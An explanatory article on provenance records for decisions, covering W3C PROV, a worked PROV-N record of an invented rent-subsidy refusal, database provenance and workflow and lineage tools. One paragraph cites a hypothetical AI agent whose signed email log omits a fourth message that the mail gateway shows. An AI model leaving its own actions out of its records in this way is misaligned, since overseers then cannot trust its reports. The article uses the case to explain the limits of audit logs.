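# Provenance records for organizational decisions: data models, methods and limits

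## What provenance records are and what a decision adds

Provenance is a record of the things, steps and responsible parties that produced or influenced something. In the art world, the word means the documented history of an object, often its chain of owners, which helps a buyer judge whether the object is genuine. Computer scientists borrowed the word for data. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), the central document of the PROV standards from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities that had a part in making, influencing or delivering some data or an object.

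Many facts about a file fall outside that definition. *Provenance XG Final Report* (Gil, Cheney and colleagues, 2010), which laid the groundwork for PROV, gives the example of a file's size. Size is metadata (data that describes other data), but it isn't provenance because it has no bearing on how the file came about. The file's creation date does count as provenance. The report also distinguishes provenance from trust, which is a judgment that readers make based partly on provenance and that depends on what they want to do with the information.

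Some related terms also need defining because people use them loosely. Data lineage is provenance limited to how data moved and changed between sources, tables and reports. An analyst can use it to trace a figure in a quarterly report back to the table that supplied it. A log is a time-ordered list of events that a system writes as it runs. A workflow engine is software that runs a defined series of steps, passes each step's output to the next, and can record both lineage and logs.

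A decision record is one document that sets out what someone decided, on what evidence, under which rule and by whose authority. In *Record Sufficiency*, an analysis of what such a document must contain, Brandes (2026) reserves the term for cases in which a person, a body or a rule had to settle an open question. Where there was nothing to settle, Brandes argues, an ordinary event log is enough.

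### A refused rent subsidy

The following case is invented. A tenant applies to a housing office for a rent subsidy. The tenant's file contains evidence that their income has recently fallen. A language model summarizes the file but leaves out the fall in income. A housing officer reads the summary and rewrites one sentence. A scoring tool gives the case a score. A letter of refusal then goes to a manager, who approves it after 40 seconds without opening the file.

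An office with ordinary software might well keep the file, both versions of the summary, the score, the letter and the time of the approval. The quality of that record depends on properties that people often confuse with one another.

Integrity means that nobody has altered the entries since the system wrote them. For example, nobody has changed the 40 seconds in the approval entry to ten minutes.

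A provenance record is complete if it contains every event it should. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI agent's log of its outgoing emails has a valid signature and lists three messages. The mail gateway, a separate system that handles all external mail, shows four from the same account. The signature makes changes to the three entries detectable, but it cannot reveal a fourth message that the agent never logged.

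Fidelity means that the record's account of the decision, including its grounds, is true. If the housing office's record wrongly lists the fall in income among the facts considered, it lacks fidelity, even if it is unaltered and no event is missing. Fidelity is the hardest of the properties to check. As Brandes points out, any procedure that reads only the record must give the same answer for a true record and a false one of the same form, so the checker needs outside evidence, such as the cited documents or a second record from a party that the decider does not control.

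### What a decision has that a dataset lacks

If the housing office traced every flow of data perfectly, a reader could trace the summary back to the file and forward to the letter. For a dataset, that is most of what anyone would want. A statistician who doubts a table asks for its sources and the steps that produced it, and can often run those steps again, but the tenant has different questions.

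The approval entry links an account to a time, but it doesn't show whether the manager had the authority to refuse a subsidy. It also doesn't show who or what effectively determined the decision: the manager who clicked, the officer who left the summary unchanged, or a tool whose number everyone followed.

A decision record also needs to identify the rule that was applied. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026), a paper on AI agents in business workflows, describes agents that choose the expected action while relying on a draft policy or an expired waiver. It proposes separating the authority and facts that governed an action from material the system merely retrieved. If the housing office's software had retrieved both this year's and last year's income limits, a trace of inputs would list both, and the tenant would still not know which of them the refusal rested on. Recording the score has the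 same limitation, because someone must also decide which scores lead to refusal. In scientific computing, according to *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), conventional records can show that one task used another's output. Where a model's output determines what happens next, the review also calls for recording the model's version, the exact input, its settings, any estimate of confidence, the decision rule and the action that followed.

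Reasons differ from causes, so a data trace can mislead about why a decision was made. The evidence of the fall in income is in the file, and the file is an input to the summary, so an accurate trace connects that evidence to the refusal. Yet the evidence played no part in the refusal, because the summary left it out, and the trace does not record omissions. Brandes draws on administrative law to add that a decision record has to be made at the time of the decision, because a reader cannot tell an honest account written later from a rationalization. United States courts judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency invoked when it acted, and they treat reasons supplied afterwards with suspicion.

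The office had other options, such as asking the tenant for more papers. Rejected options like this one usually produce no output for a data trace to follow, but planners and software designers have long had notations that record the issues, options and arguments behind a choice. Brandes objects that these notations have no place for the authority or rule that settled the matter, the limits of the resulting status, or a way to challenge the decision.

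Finally, the manager's judgment leaves no file. The forty seconds are some evidence of how closely the manager reviewed the case, but the manager may have discussed it with the officer that morning, or may have read nothing. Zhao makes the general point that a logged confirmation shows an event in an interface under somebody's account, and that even a formal grant of permission does not show what the person understood. Brandes proposes a modest remedy, that the record state which elements nobody can repeat. This would help keep readers from mistaking a judgment for a computation.

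Overall, Brandes argues that organizations usually keep the inputs to a decision and its outcome, but less often the step in between. Brandes offers this as an observation, without a survey to support it, but it fits the way the technology developed.

### From source tags to a web standard

Research on provenance in databases goes back at least to 1990, when Wang and Madnick's *A Polygen Model for Heterogeneous Database Systems* addressed the question "where is the data from". They had looked at more than forty commercial products for combining databases and found none that could answer it. In their example, a journalist wants the names of chief executives with an MBA from a particular school. The names come from a company database, while an alumni database only determines which of them appear. Wang and Madnick argued that a decision maker may need to know about both databases.

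Their solution turns every cell of a table into a triple (*d*, *o*, *i*), where *d* is the value, *o* is the set of databases it came from, and *i* is the set of intermediate databases whose data led to its selection. The tags change as a query runs. A filter that compares two columns adds the source databases of those columns to *i*. Subtracting one table from another adds all of the second table's sources to *i*, because a row survives only if it matches nothing in that table. Provenance could thus cover material that shaped a result without appearing in it, but not material that should have shaped the result and did not, which is the tenant's complaint.

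Later database researchers refined the idea. Some traced where a value had been copied from, others which input records sufficed to justify a result, and others the operations that combined them. The larger push came from science. *The Rationale of PROV* (Moreau, Groth and colleagues, 2015), a retrospective by members of the W3C group, explains why workflow engines and provenance developed together. Scientists needed a record to reproduce experiments, and they could read it because they had designed the workflows themselves. The engines called services on distant machines, so purely local logs were inadequate. Every step also passed through one central piece of software, which developers could easily equip to record it. The housing office does not meet this last condition, because the step from what the manager sees to pressing the approve button does not pass through any such software.

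By 2006 many systems recorded provenance, but in different ways. At a workshop in Chicago that May, some 50 researchers discussed standardization and concluded that they first had to understand one another's systems. This led to a shared exercise, which Moreau, Ludäscher and colleagues (2008) describe in *The first provenance challenge*. Every team received the same workflow for processing brain scans, which aligned four scans with a reference image, reshaped them, averaged them, cut the average along three axes and converted the slices into pictures. Teams could run the real software or substitute dummy steps, because the exercise was about the provenance records. They then had to answer nine queries, such as finding everything that caused a particular picture to be as it was, or finding every alignment with a certain setting that ran on a Monday. The queries all concerned steps, files,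 settings and users' annotations, and none covered why somebody had chosen a setting or who was entitled to choose it.

Most teams could handle all the queries, but Moreau and colleagues could not tell whether the teams' answers were equivalent. Some queries were ambiguous, and the field lacked a common vocabulary.

Even the number of teams is uncertain. The published article gives sixteen, but an earlier draft by Moreau and colleagues and the 2015 retrospective both give seventeen. The challenge's list of teams, Moreau's *Participating Teams (First Challenge)* (2006), also has seventeen entries, including one from Cardiff University that is absent from the sixteen systems named in a later draft. The Cardiff team probably took part but did not write up its work for the journal, though this is a guess.

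The second challenge ran from December 2006 to June 2007 and drew 14 teams. The premise was that different systems had run different parts of one workflow, and each team had to query the others' records as if they were its own. The discussions led to the Open Provenance Model, a common format for exchanging such records. *The open provenance model core specification (v1.1)* (Moreau, Clifford and colleagues, 2011) sets out a model intended to describe the provenance of any "thing", whether or not a computer produced it. In the third challenge, from March to June 2009, teams exported records in the new format and imported one another's.

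Moreau and Groth planned a fourth challenge, which they describe in *The Fourth and Last Provenance Challenge*. They wanted to move away from the series' strong focus on scientific workflows and include scenarios with users. They also wanted someone to do something useful with provenance, because they saw little point in capturing it otherwise. They called the challenge off when the W3C took on the task of making systems compatible, because the same people could not do both.

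The W3C had started with an exploratory group, which worked from September 2009 to November 2010 and collected 33 use cases. The group's work covered decisions. One of the scenarios that Gil and colleagues developed from the use cases follows research on a fictitious disease, "owl flu", from hospital reports into the briefing papers that civil servants use to identify policy options. Another concerns a supplier that must prove its work met a contract. The formal working group that began in April 2011 had the narrower job of defining a language in which systems could exchange provenance. It published its main specifications on 30 April 2013 and, according to W3C's *Provenance Working Group* page, closed on 19 June. As Moreau and colleagues observe in the retrospective, PROV can represent what people do as readily as what software does. But a person or program still has to write the description,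 and there is often no engine to do this for human activity.

### Which evidence answers which question

Whether any record could adequately describe the refused subsidy is partly a design question and partly an empirical one. A specification can establish what a record can hold, but not whether a busy manager would fill it in truthfully. There are several kinds of evidence, each suited to a different question.

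| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Specifications and systems in use | What can a record express, and what does existing software capture automatically? |
| Proposals | What do researchers think a record of a decision needs beyond a record of data? |
| Prototypes | Can developers build software that captures AI output, human edits and approvals together? |
| Formal analysis | What can a given set of logs never prove, however well someone protects them? |
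| Experiments | When researchers control what goes into a decision, does the record match what shaped it? |
| Surveys and published records | What do practitioners report about keeping records, and what do organizations publish? |
| Inquiries | When a real decision went wrong, could investigators reconstruct how it came about? |

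## The W3C PROV standards, with one decision written out

A PROV record is a set of statements, most of which link one thing to another, so a reader can draw it as a graph. Moreau and Missier name the relations in the past tense ("was generated by") because provenance describes what happened. The arrows in the graph therefore run from a result back to its origins. An office manual on how staff should handle applications isn't provenance in this sense, although a record can refer to it.

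### Three types and seven relations

PROV has three basic types. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects. Moreau and Missier give a file, a car and an idea as examples. An activity, such as editing a file, takes time and involves entities, for instance by using, changing or producing them. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, for an entity's existence or for what another agent does.

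That responsibility can be very small. Moreau and Missier count grammar-checking software as an agent in the preparation of a document. In their retrospective on the design, Moreau and colleagues explain that a person or a program becomes an agent only when a statement in the record gives it responsibility for something. Calling a language model an agent in PROV therefore does not establish whether anyone could hold it to account.

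Seven relations connect the three types.

| Relation | Meaning | In the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Generation (`wasGeneratedBy`) | An activity finishes producing a new entity, which was not available for use before | The model's run generates the first summary |
| Usage (`used`) | An activity begins to use an entity, which could not have affected the activity before | Drafting the letter uses the score |
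| Communication (`wasInformedBy`) | One activity uses some unspecified entity that another activity generated | The approval uses something that came out of the drafting |
| Derivation (`wasDerivedFrom`) | Somebody or something transforms an entity into another, updates it, or builds a new entity from it | The officer's version of the summary derives from the model's |
| Attribution (`wasAttributedTo`) | An agent bears some responsibility for an entity's existence | The office attributes the edited summary to the officer |
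| Association (`wasAssociatedWith`) | An agent had a role in an activity and bears responsibility for it | The manager has a role in the approval |
| Delegation (`actedOnBehalfOf`) | One agent acts for another, which keeps some responsibility for the outcome | The manager acts for the housing office |

Communication and attribution are shortcuts. Communication leaves out the entity that passed between two activities, and attribution leaves out the activity through which an agent produced something. They are useful when the omitted entity or activity is unknown or doesn't matter.

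Association is deliberately loose, which matters for the tenant's question about who really determined the refusal. The exploratory group that preceded the standard had asked for a relation for an agent controlling an activity, but the working group chose a weaker one. Moreau and colleagues explain that a spectator at a play, an actor in it, its director and its funder can all be associated with the performance. A record can add a role, such as "director", but PROV does not define the roles. To illustrate delegation, Moreau and Missier describe a student who acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them are responsible in some way, but PROV does not specify to what degree.

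### Plans, versions and records about records

In PROV, a plan is an entity that represents the actions or steps an agent intends to take to achieve a goal. A record can attach a plan to an association, for example to state that the manager relied on a certain policy when carrying out the approval. A plan can take any form, including a baking recipe or a computer script. If an association has no plan attached, the agent may have had no plan, or the record may not identify it. A tenant who finds no policy attached to the approval therefore cannot conclude that the manager applied no rule.

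A revision is a derivation in which the new entity is a new version of the old one and keeps substantial content from it. PROV has no standard way to state what changed. The officer rewrote one sentence of the summary, but the graph would look the same if the officer had rewritten half of it. Readers can tell the difference only if the record also keeps both texts.

Things that change need more care, because an entity has fixed aspects. Suppose another payslip arrives on Friday. The housing office still has one file for the tenant, but Monday's file and Friday's are two entities in PROV if the difference matters. Monday's file is a *specialization* of the tenant's file in general, because it has all the general file's fixed aspects plus the date. Monday's file and Friday's are *alternates*, meaning that they present aspects of the same thing. If a record refers only to the general file, it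 doesn't show which papers were in the file when the model ran.

PROV can also describe the provenance of a provenance record. A bundle is a named set of statements that is itself an entity, so PROV can record who wrote it and when. The approval software's automatic entries could form one bundle, dated March. The manager's recollections after a complaint could form another, dated June, and a reader would at least see that the second account came later. The two accounts may contradict each other. The exploratory group had asked that contradictory descriptions be allowed to coexist, and the rules for checking a PROV document treat each bundle separately.

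### The documents of the family

PROV-DM defines concepts, and other documents define the file formats. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013) lists twelve PROV documents, including itself. Four are Recommendations, which W3C endorses as stable standards. For these, the working group had to show that developers could implement them and exchange records. The other eight are Notes, which had no such requirement.

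| Document | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| PROV-Overview | Note | Guide to the whole family |
| PROV-Primer | Note | Introduction, and for many users the only document they need |
| PROV-DM | Recommendation | The data model |
| PROV-N | Recommendation | A notation that people can read |
| PROV-CONSTRAINTS | Recommendation | Rules for checking whether a record is consistent |
| PROV-O | Recommendation | The model as a formal vocabulary for linked data on the web |
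| PROV-XML | Note | A format for systems that exchange XML |
| PROV-AQ | Note | Ways to locate and retrieve provenance over the web |
| PROV-DC | Note | Mapping to Dublin Core, a widely used vocabulary for describing documents |
| PROV-Dictionary | Note | Provenance of collections whose members have keys |
| PROV-SEM | Note | The meaning of the model in first-order logic |
| PROV-Links | Note | Links between descriptions in different bundles |

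Moreau and colleagues count thirteen, because they include a report on software that had implemented PROV.

### The refused subsidy in PROV-N

In this version of the housing case, the scoring tool uses the edited summary, and the draft letter is also based on it. The manager's approval screen shows the letter beside the edited summary. Once the manager approves the letter, it becomes the refusal that the tenant receives.

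```
agent(model, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])                  // 1
wasAssociatedWith(summarize, model, -)                          // 2
wasDerivedFrom(summary1, file, summarize, -, -)                 // 3
wasDerivedFrom(summary2, summary1, edit, -, -,
               [prov:type='prov:Revision'])                     // 4
wasAssociatedWith(edit, officer, -)                             // 5
used(rate, summary2, -)                                         // 6
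wasGeneratedBy(score, rate, -)                                  // 7
used(draft, summary2, -)                                        // 8
used(draft, score, -)                                           // 9
wasGeneratedBy(letter, draft, -)                                // 10
activity(approve, 2026-03-02T10:15:00, 2026-03-02T10:15:40)     // 11
used(approve, letter, -)                                        // 12
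used(approve, summary2, -)                                      // 13
wasGeneratedBy(refusal, approve, -)                             // 14
wasAssociatedWith(approve, manager, policy)                     // 15
actedOnBehalfOf(manager, office, approve)                       // 16
```

Each statement has a name followed by an ordered list of terms. In a relation, the thing that came later in time is generally listed first, so line 3 means that the first summary derives from the file by way of the activity `summarize`. Because a term's position determines its meaning, *PROV-N* (Moreau, Missier and colleagues, 2013) uses a dash to mark an optional term that the writer has left out. The dash at the end of line 6 stands for the time at which the scoring tool began to use the summary. The formal grammar requires the dash there, although some examples in PROV-DM omit it. A complete file would also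 have opening and closing lines and would declare the namespace that the names belong to.

Line 1 identifies the model as a software agent. Line 4 records the officer's edit as a revision, and line 11 records that the approval took forty seconds. Line 15 links the manager's part in the approval to the policy, which appears as the third term, the position for a plan. Line 16 records that the manager acted for the office.

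PROV-DM contains a similar example, about how W3C publishes its own drafts. A policy governs publication, every publication needs a request, and the director must approve the first version of a document. Moreau and Missier present this as the kind of record W3C could keep so that auditors can check whether staff followed the procedure. The designers therefore had administrative decisions in mind from the start, at least as far as procedure goes.

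### Two queries by hand

The first query retrieves everything upstream of the refusal. Line 14 leads from the refusal to the approval. Lines 12 and 13 lead from there to the letter and the edited summary, line 15 to the manager and the policy, and line 16 to the office. The letter leads through lines 8 to 10 to the drafting, the score and the edited summary again. The score leads through lines 6 and 7 to the scoring activity. The edited summary leads through lines 4 and 5 to the officer, the edit and the model's summary, and lines 2 and 3 lead to the model and the file.

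That makes fifteen items: six entities, five activities and four agents. No agent is associated with the drafting or the scoring, because none is named in the record and PROV does not require one. These omissions are part of what makes the result useful, since an auditor would want to ask about both.

Software may also miss the policy. PROV has a general relation, `wasInfluencedBy`, which its designers intended mainly for queries like this one. *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, Missier and colleagues, 2013) lists the more specific relations that imply it. An association implies that the agent influenced the activity, but nothing in the list covers the plan, which here is the policy. A program that repeatedly followed `wasInfluencedBy` from the refusal would return fourteen of the fifteen items and omit the policy under which the manager acted.

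The second query searches forward instead, to find which letters the faulty summary affected. The model's summary leads to the edited one, which went into the scoring, the drafting and the approval. Those activities produced the score, the letter and the refusal, so the query returns the letter and the refusal it became.

Now suppose that the officer also had the edited summary open while writing to the same tenant about a parking permit:

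```
used(draft2, summary2, -)
wasGeneratedBy(permit_letter, draft2, -)
```

The forward search also returns the parking letter, even if nothing in the summary had any bearing on it. A stricter search that followed only derivations would find the edited summary but none of the letters, including the refusal, because nobody has recorded a derivation for them. An office that wanted to recall every affected letter would probably choose the looser search and have someone read the results.

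### What the constraints check

PROV-DM lets people write statements that make no sense together. PROV-CONSTRAINTS defines which records are *valid*, a term Cheney and colleagues use roughly as logicians use "consistent". A checking program first expands abbreviations, adds statements that follow from those already present, and merges statements about the same item. It then looks for contradictions. Cheney and colleagues prove that the first stage always finishes. Moreau, Huynh and Michaelides describe ProvValidator, an online service that runs such checks.

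Uniqueness rules require that all the statements about one item fit together. If one line gives only the start of the approval and another gives only its end, the program merges them. Suppose, however, that someone who wants the review to look more thorough adds this line to the record:

```
activity(approve, 2026-03-02T10:15:00, 2026-03-02T10:25:00)
```

The approval now has two end times, which the program cannot merge, so the record is invalid. But if the same person deletes line 11 before adding the new one, the record is valid. The constraints detect contradictions within a record, but protecting its integrity requires other means, such as signatures.

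Ordering rules cover when activities start and end, and when entities are generated, used and invalidated. An entity is invalidated when it stops being available, for instance because it has expired. An activity can use an entity only after the entity is generated and before it is invalidated. Usage and generation must also happen between the start and end of the activity concerned. A derived entity must be strictly newer than its source. If the record also stated that the model's summary derives from the officer's version, each summary would have to be newer than the other, and the check would fail.

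These ordering checks do not use clock times. A record can be valid even if it puts the edited summary's generation at eleven o'clock and its use in the drafting at nine. Because clocks on different web systems may disagree, Cheney and colleagues rely on the order that the relations imply. They allow software to flag suspicious times but do not require it. Flagging them would be sensible in an office whose approvals all run through one system.

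PROV also allows some odd records because it forbids loops in the order of events only when they involve a derivation. The working group could not agree to forbid other loops, and the standard treats the events in them as simultaneous. A valid record can therefore state that the letter triggered its own drafting, or that the manager and the office each acted for the other in the same approval. The second example is awkward for anyone who hopes to settle a question of authority by checking validity.

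The constraints also fix what a program may add to a record. These are some of the permitted inferences, applied to the housing case:

- The drafting generated the letter and the approval used it, so the drafting informed the approval.
- The edited summary derives from the model's by way of the edit, so the edit used the one and generated the other.
- The edited summary is a revision of the model's, so the two are alternates.
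- The manager acted for the office in the approval, so the office also has an association with the approval.

Most of the inferences work in only one direction. If a document is attributed to an officer, a program may infer that the officer took part in some activity that generated it. But the program cannot conclude that everything an activity produced is attributable to an officer just because the officer took part in it.

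### Whether derivation is transitive

If the refusal derives from the letter and the letter derives from the summary, PROV has no rule for concluding that the refusal derives from the summary. Moreau and colleagues report that the working group considered making derivation transitive but could not agree, because in some cases transitivity does not obviously hold.

In the housing office, such a case would arise if a memo quoted only one sentence from the edited summary, and the officer had written that sentence. The memo would derive from the edited summary, and the edited summary from the model's summary, but none of the model's text would reach the memo. People who need a transitive relation can define their own or treat derivation as transitive in a particular query. Whoever runs the query is then responsible for that assumption.

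Communication between activities isn't transitive either, because of timing. A record might treat the officer's whole working day as one activity. In the morning the officer finishes a letter, which a colleague then posts. In the afternoon the officer opens the faulty summary. The summarizing informed the officer's day, and that day informed the posting, but the summary came too late to affect the letter. PROV does not require an activity to use its inputs before it generates its outputs, unless someone has recorded a derivation between them. A forward search from the summary would therefore also return the morning's letter. Recording shorter activities would avoid this but make the record longer.

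### A record that is valid and false

In the housing case, the manager never opened the file. Here is one more line for the record:

```
wasDerivedFrom(refusal, file, approve, -, -)
```

It means that the refusal drew on the file, by way of the approval. None of the other sixteen statements conflicts with this, so the record stays valid. The program that checks the record then adds a second false statement, that the approval used the file, because a derivation by way of a known activity implies a usage.

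PROV-SEM (Cheney 2013) treats a record as a theory in logic and shows that valid records correspond to satisfiable theories, meaning that every statement in the record holds in some possible course of events. A careful forger can easily meet that standard. Validity is still worth checking because it catches software errors that would make every later query unreliable, but it gives the tenant no evidence about the record's fidelity.

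### From usage to influence

PROV's most important limitation for decisions is in how it defines derivation. Moreau and Missier illustrate this limitation with a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The painting activity used the paint and generated the picture, but one would not normally describe the picture as derived from that paint. Derivation therefore requires both a chain of usage and generation and some effect of the old entity on the new one. PROV does not specify how to establish that effect, and Moreau and Missier state that a derivation is "determined by unspecified means".

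This causes little trouble for much ordinary computation. Moreau and Missier's example is a program that counts the characters in the string "abcd" and returns 4. The programmer knows that the output depends on the input and can have the software record a derivation each time it runs.

The manager's approval is different because the graph's sixteen lines do not show whether the manager relied on the edited summary. Line 13 records that the approval used the summary, since the screen displayed it, and line 14 records that the approval generated the refusal. The manager may have read the summary and relied on it, looked only at the letter, or pressed the button while talking on the telephone. Lines 13 and 14 would be identical in each case. Somebody would need evidence from outside the graph to decide whether to add a derivation.

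PROV's general notion of influence does not close the gap. Cheney and colleagues let a program infer from any usage that the entity influenced the *activity*, so a program can infer from line 13 that the edited summary influenced the approval. But Moreau and Missier define influence as a capacity to have an effect by means such as usage, and the inference rule does not cover what the activity produced. An auditor who reads "the summary influenced the approval" in a generated report could easily think that the summary persuaded the manager, when the software has established only that it loaded the summary.

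Line 3 links the summary to the file as a whole, so the record also doesn't show that the model left out the fall in income. PROV allows the file to be a collection with each paper as a member, and the office could then record a derivation from each paper that contributed to the summary. This would help somewhat, because the payslips would have no such line. But PROV has no statement that means "was not derived from", so a missing line might mean that the payslips had no effect or that nobody recorded the derivation.

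### What PROV has no terms for

PROV-DM's complete index of types and relations has no term for approval, rejection, a reason or ignored advice. The word `approve` in the listing is only a name, and the software would process it the same way if it were `activity7`.

If the manager rejected the letter instead, the review would still use the letter and the summary, and it might generate a note to the officer. The office could record that the review invalidated the letter, since invalidation covers things that still exist but no longer have effect, such as an expired voucher. But a letter that lapsed because a deadline passed could have the same kind of statement. Moreau and Missier include an example in which an "approval document" ends an editing activity. That phrase, too, is a label the example's writer chose, and a program needs separate instructions to treat it as an approval.

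PROV does not represent reasons well either. The office could make "income above the limit" an entity and record that the approval used it in the role of a ground for refusal, but PROV does not define that role. PROV also has no way to express that one consideration outweighed another.

Ignored advice is probably the hardest case. Suppose the officer had attached a note that recommended asking the tenant for more papers. The record would show that the approval used the note whether the manager followed it or read it and disagreed. Software that records whatever it displays would produce the same line even if the manager never looked at the note. If the note stayed in a folder that the manager did not open, it would have no link to the refusal, so the upstream query would miss it, even though the tenant might care about it more than about anything the query does return.

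### Why the designers kept the core small

These omissions follow from choices the designers made for other purposes. According to the retrospective by Moreau and colleagues, the designers meant the standard to cover concepts that existing provenance vocabularies shared, without going beyond the state of the art. They wanted it to suit as many kinds of application as possible without anticipating their uses. The core had to be quick and easy to apply, even for someone who had not read most of the documents.

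The exploratory group found evidence of such a core when it compared many earlier vocabularies. Although these were built for different purposes, they had roughly the same central concepts, which correspond to entities, activities and agents. The working group also wanted to serve both users who only wish to state that a certain person wrote a web page and users who need to track every version of a dataset. The designers called the first kind of provenance "scruffy" and the second "proper", and they wanted a writer to be able to start with a simple statement and add detail later. This is why line 3 could have been just `wasDerivedFrom(summary1, file)`.

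The group applied the same caution to the constraints. A rule had to have a plausible motivation, have no intuitive counterexamples, and take a form that a program could always check. The group weakened or dropped rules that proved controversial. A rule about when a manager has truly considered a document would probably have failed these tests, and the designers' choice to leave the matter to others seems reasonable.

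Any community can extend PROV for its specialized field by adding types, roles and attributes, provided that it preserves the meaning of the existing terms. A housing office could label the activity in line 11 as an approval and the one in the alternative case as a rejection. Other software could still read the rest of the graph, which is an advantage over a private format. But if a second office calls its rejections "declined", a program that reads both records cannot identify the two labels as equivalent unless someone supplies a mapping.

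Extensions also inherit PROV's core rules. Suppose the housing office defines "considered and rejected" as a special kind of usage and marks the officer's note that way. Software that supports the extension will display the manager's disagreement correctly, but software that supports only PROV will treat this as an ordinary usage, apply the standard inference, and list the rejected advice among the things that influenced the approval. That is accurate in PROV's sense of influence, but a tenant reading the list could not tell that the manager had decided against the advice.

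## Workflow engines and data-lineage systems in use

Someone could write the housing record's sixteen lines by hand, but no office would do that for every letter it sends. Software has to produce such records during its ordinary work, and what it can record depends on where in the system it runs. A database can trace a result to the rows it came from. A workflow engine can trace the files that pass between steps, and the tools in a data pipeline (a chain of programs that regularly move and transform data) can each report the jobs they run. An operating system can record every file that any program opens or saves, but not why.

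In *The lifecycle of provenance metadata and its associated challenges and opportunities*, Missier (2016) writes that anyone capturing provenance has to determine which events the software can observe, in how much detail, and what to do when several systems' observations overlap and disagree.

### Inside a database query

A database query is written in a formal language, so its meaning determines exactly which rows contribute to the result. Suppose the housing office wants a list of tenants with verified income. A tenant qualifies with a payslip from a registered employer or with a tax notice. The database holds three relevant rows.

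| Row | Table | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | Payslips | Tenant 41, Harbor Bakery |
| *s* | Registered employers | Harbor Bakery |
| *t* | Tax notices | Tenant 41 |

The query matches payslips to registered employers, takes the tenants' numbers, and merges them with the numbers in the tax notices. It returns a single row, tenant 41.

*Where-provenance* identifies the cells from which the database copied a value. The number 41 comes from *r* and *t*. Row *s* helped the tenant onto the list, but no part of it appears there. *Why-provenance* gives the sets of input rows that are each enough to justify the result, which here are {*r*, *s*} and {*t*}. *How-provenance* shows how the query combined the rows, in this case

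*r*·*s* + *t*

The multiplication means the query needed both rows together, and the addition means there was an alternative. Moreau et al. trace the first two ideas to Buneman et al. and the last to Green et al.

Now suppose the office finds that the payslip is a forgery and deletes row *r*. To see the effect, replace *r* with zero:

0·*s* + *t* = *t*

Tenant 41 stays on the list, now only because of the tax notice. If the office then deletes *t* too, the expression becomes zero and the tenant drops out. With only a list of contributing rows, {*r*, *s*, *t*}, the office would have had to run the query again to find this out.

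The same expression has other uses. Setting every row to one gives 1·1 + 1 = 2, the number of separate ways the tenant qualified. Setting each row to true or false according to whether an auditor trusts it shows whether the trusted rows alone support the result. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen worked out this algebra in *Provenance Semirings* (2007). It is useful because the database computes the expression once, and people can later evaluate it for purposes nobody anticipated.

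The original algebra covers queries that select, match and merge rows. Listing tenants without verified income requires an extension, because the result depends on which rows are absent. Database researchers have also studied "why-not" provenance, which explains why an expected row is missing from a result, for example by finding the condition that filtered it out. This is closer to the tenant's complaint than anything in PROV, because it starts from something that should have been there, but it relies on the query's explicit rules. When a language model writes a summary and the housing software stores it, the database receives only the finished text. No expression connects its sentences to the payslips or explains why one payslip is not reflected in it.

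### Planned and executed steps in workflows

A workflow engine usually records only the inputs and outputs of each step. It can record that a summarizing step took in a tenant's file and produced a summary, but not which pages the model drew on. Missier contrasts this coarse-grained provenance with the fine-grained kind that databases offer.

Unlike a database, a workflow engine has a plan of the process. *Prospective provenance* describes the steps a process is supposed to have, and *retrospective provenance* describes what happened in a particular run. PROV lets a record point to a plan but has no terms for the plan's internal structure. ProvONE, an extension of PROV for scientific workflows, adds these terms. It represents a workflow as a set of programs with input and output ports, joined by channels, and links each execution in the record to the program it carried out.

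In the housing office, the plan might have five steps: summarize, edit, score, draft and approve. If the record of a run includes every step except the edit, a query can compare it with the plan and find the omission. Without the plan, the auditor would see four activities and have no way to tell from the record that a fifth was expected. However, the comparison can miss work done outside the engine. An officer who copied the summary into a word processor, edited it there and pasted it back would seem to have skipped the edit.

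At the time of Missier's overview, DataONE, a federation of environmental data repositories, was using ProvONE in production. The software automatically captured provenance when researchers ran R or Matlab scripts that accessed the repositories' data, and users could search for datasets by their provenance.

Workflow Run RO-Crate is designed to move such records between engines. An RO-Crate is a package of research files with a machine-readable description. *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2024) defines three profiles for describing runs, which differ in how much information an engine has to supply.

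| Profile | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Process Run Crate | Tools that somebody ran, with their inputs and outputs, even if no formal workflow connected them |
| Workflow Run Crate | The workflow's definition, with the inputs and outputs of the run as a whole |
| Provenance Run Crate | The execution of each step as well, linked to the corresponding step in the definition |

An office that kept only a Workflow Run Crate could show which version of its procedure produced the refusal, but it would need the most detailed profile to show that the edit took place.

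Comparing a plan with its execution requires the plan to exist before the run, which is less and less often the case in scientific computing. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* describes a range of arrangements, from a model that performs one fixed step to a model that the workflow keeps retraining on its own results. In DeepDriveMD, a system for simulating molecules, models learn from the simulations so far and pick out interesting molecular shapes, which influence later simulations. No complete list of tasks exists at the start, so an auditor has no fixed plan to compare with the run. Restarting such a workflow after a failure is also harder and, according to the review, may require a consistent snapshot of the simulation, the model and the history of which data the model selected.

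### Events from data pipelines

At many companies, no single engine handles all the data. One tool may load it overnight, another may transform it and a third may draw the charts. OpenLineage, an open standard, gives these tools a common format for sending messages to a central collector.

Its vocabulary has three basic elements. A job is a defined, usually recurring process, such as a nightly update of income statistics, and a run is one execution of a job. This distinction resembles the one between plan and execution in workflows. A dataset is a table, file or similar object that a job reads or writes. A run event records the time, the run's unique identifier, its job, its state (such as started, completed or failed), and any input and output datasets. Job events and dataset events describe things that do not depend on a run, such as where a job's code is stored or what columns a table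 has.

For example, a loading tool might send a message at 02:00 that a run of `load_incomes` has started and is reading the table `payslips`. At 02:04 it sends another message, with the same run identifier, that the run has finished and has written the table `incomes`. An hour later, a different tool reports that it has read `incomes` and written `quarterly_report`. Neither tool has any information about the other, so the collector can connect `quarterly_report` to `payslips` only because both tools used the name `incomes` for the same table.

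This design lets an organization add tools one at a time, but it is fragile. If the second tool had called the table `housing_incomes`, the collector would hold two shorter chains and report no error. A tool without an OpenLineage connection sends no events, and this is usually true of a spreadsheet that an analyst fills in by hand.

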